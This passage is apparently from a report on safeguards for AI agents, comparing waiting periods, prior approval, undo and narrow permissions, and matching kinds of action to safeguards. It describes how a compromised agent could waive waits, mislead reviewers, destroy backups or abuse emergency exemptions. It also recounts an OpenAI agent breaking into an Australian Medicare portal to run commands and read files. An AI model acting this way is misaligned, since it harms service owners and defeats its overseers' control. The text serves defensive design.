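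Narrower permissions work only if the owner knows in advance what the agent will need and the service offers permissions that specific. At PocketOS, a token for managing web domains could also delete the database. If an agent keeps stopping to ask for more access, a busy owner may give it full access to end the interruptions.

Narrow permissions also cannot block bad uses of a power the agent needs without blocking the good ones. An agent allowed to email clients can send one client another client's plans. The founder could limit the agent to drafting emails, but would then have to send them all.

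### The four safeguards compared

| | Wait | Prior approval | Undo | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner's silence means | The action goes ahead | The service usually blocks the action | The result stands | Nothing, since no answer is necessary |
| Delay to legitimate work | The full period every time | Until somebody answers | Usually seconds | None, unless the agent needs something extra |
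| Dependence on a watcher | High, because somebody must object in time | High for getting work done, but an absent reviewer is safe | Somebody or something must notice the problem while undo is possible | Low after the owner has set the limits |
| How it fails if the agent is compromised | The agent waives the wait or hides the notice | The agent misleads the reviewer or answers the request itself | The agent destroys the backups or acts by another route | The agent misuses the powers it has |

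A wait does worst on the first and third rows because it doesn't protect an inattentive owner. Unlike approval, it lets work continue when the owner is away. It can also stop an unwanted action that an undo system would treat as valid or that the agent's permissions allow. The case for a wait is therefore strongest when narrower permissions have already removed most dangerous requests and only the owner can judge the few that remain.

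### Once information is out

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents presented to parliament. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It was researching medical spending and turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from another agency.

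The agent found a way to run commands on the server through its public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program's files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files, but that the prime minister said there was no evidence it had reached personal information. In Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), the deputy prime minister said the data consisted of aggregated statistics and called the impact "relatively minor". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and explained that the access had happened during internal training and evaluation.

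A waiting period for account changes would not have helped here. The agent did not request a change or use a credential, so no rule about either would have applied. A lock after a change would have been too late, because the agent would already have read the file. If the portal had held patients' records, no later objection could have made them private again. Narrower permissions on Medicare accounts would not have helped either, since the agent did not need an account. The portal needed repair, and OpenAI needed to set tighter limits on what its agent could do to other people's servers.

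Delays can still prevent some disclosures if the service recognises them beforehand. The firm's file host could wait three days before exporting its whole client archive, but delaying every file the agent opens would make the agent useless. AWS's baseline and Zhai's classes both treat reading as safe, which is reasonable for public web pages but not for confidential records. For those, the owner should limit which records the agent can open and how many, and use approval or a wait for bulk exports.

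The breach also shows how slowly a warning can reach the right person. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September. The message went to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check. On Monday they started testing whether the flaw was real. If the email had been a notice with a three-day deadline, the deadline would have passed on Sunday.

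### Actions that must not wait

If a thief copies the key to the firm's hosting account, the thief can keep copying and deleting files until the host cancels the key. A three-day wait before cancelling it would give the thief three more days of access. Cancelling the key is also the best repair after an agent has published it by mistake.

Security flaws also need urgent repair. Information Age reports that OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident internally by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. A compulsory wait before repairs would also leave a known flaw unfixed, although nobody intended the delay in this case as a safeguard.

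Protective actions therefore need an exemption, and attackers will try to use it. A hijacked agent could ask registrar A to "secure" the account by cancelling the founder's login. The service should judge such a request by what it does and ignore the reason the agent gives. An action could skip the wait if it meets these conditions:

- It only takes power away. Issuing a new key or adding a new administrator is a separate request.
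- The owner can restore what it takes away. The service can suspend a key immediately but should wait before erasing it, as AWS does with encryption keys.
- It leaves the owner's own login, contact details and right to object untouched.
- The service notifies the owner immediately through the separate channel.

Even a reversible suspension can cause damage. If the firm's website depends on the suspended key, the site may go down. The host could issue a replacement with no more permissions than the old key, but should give it to the founder, not the agent. The site might then stay down until the founder wakes up, which is better than giving a possible thief a new key.

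An agent could also suspend one key after another and bring the firm to a halt. It should always be able to give up its own access, but the service should limit how many other people's keys the agent can suspend before the founder replies.

A security patch does not meet the first condition, because it adds new code, and an attacker could present a malicious update as an urgent fix. Keeping the previous version would let the owner remove the malicious update later, but would not recover any data it had already copied. It is safer to switch off the faulty feature immediately and have a second person check the patch before installing it. A few hours offline would do little harm to a statistics portal, but a hospital may have to patch its booking system first and check the patch afterwards.

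### Matching actions to safeguards

The table assumes that the owner has already withheld every power the agent does not need.

| Kind of action | Main safeguard | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Editing an ordinary setting | Undo | A record of the old setting that the agent cannot alter |
| Deleting stored data | A wait before the service erases the data | A backup that the agent's credentials cannot reach |
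| Changing a recovery email | A lock after the change | Notices and password resets continue to go to the old address |
| Transferring a domain | A wait, with notice through a separate channel | Permission for named domains and one destination account |
| Making a routine payment | A spending limit | Standing approval for named recipients |
| Making a large or unusual payment | Prior approval | A short wait afterwards |
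| Reading confidential records | Permission for only the records the task requires | A limit on volume, with approval or a wait for bulk exports |
| Sending or publishing confidential material | Prior approval | An automatic check of the whole task, as in Cordon |
| Giving a person or program new access | Prior approval | An expiry date |
| Suspending a stolen key or switching off a faulty feature | Immediate action | Notice to the owner, easy restoration, and a wait before permanent deletion |
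| Installing an urgent security patch | A quick check by a second person | The faulty feature stays off until the check is complete |
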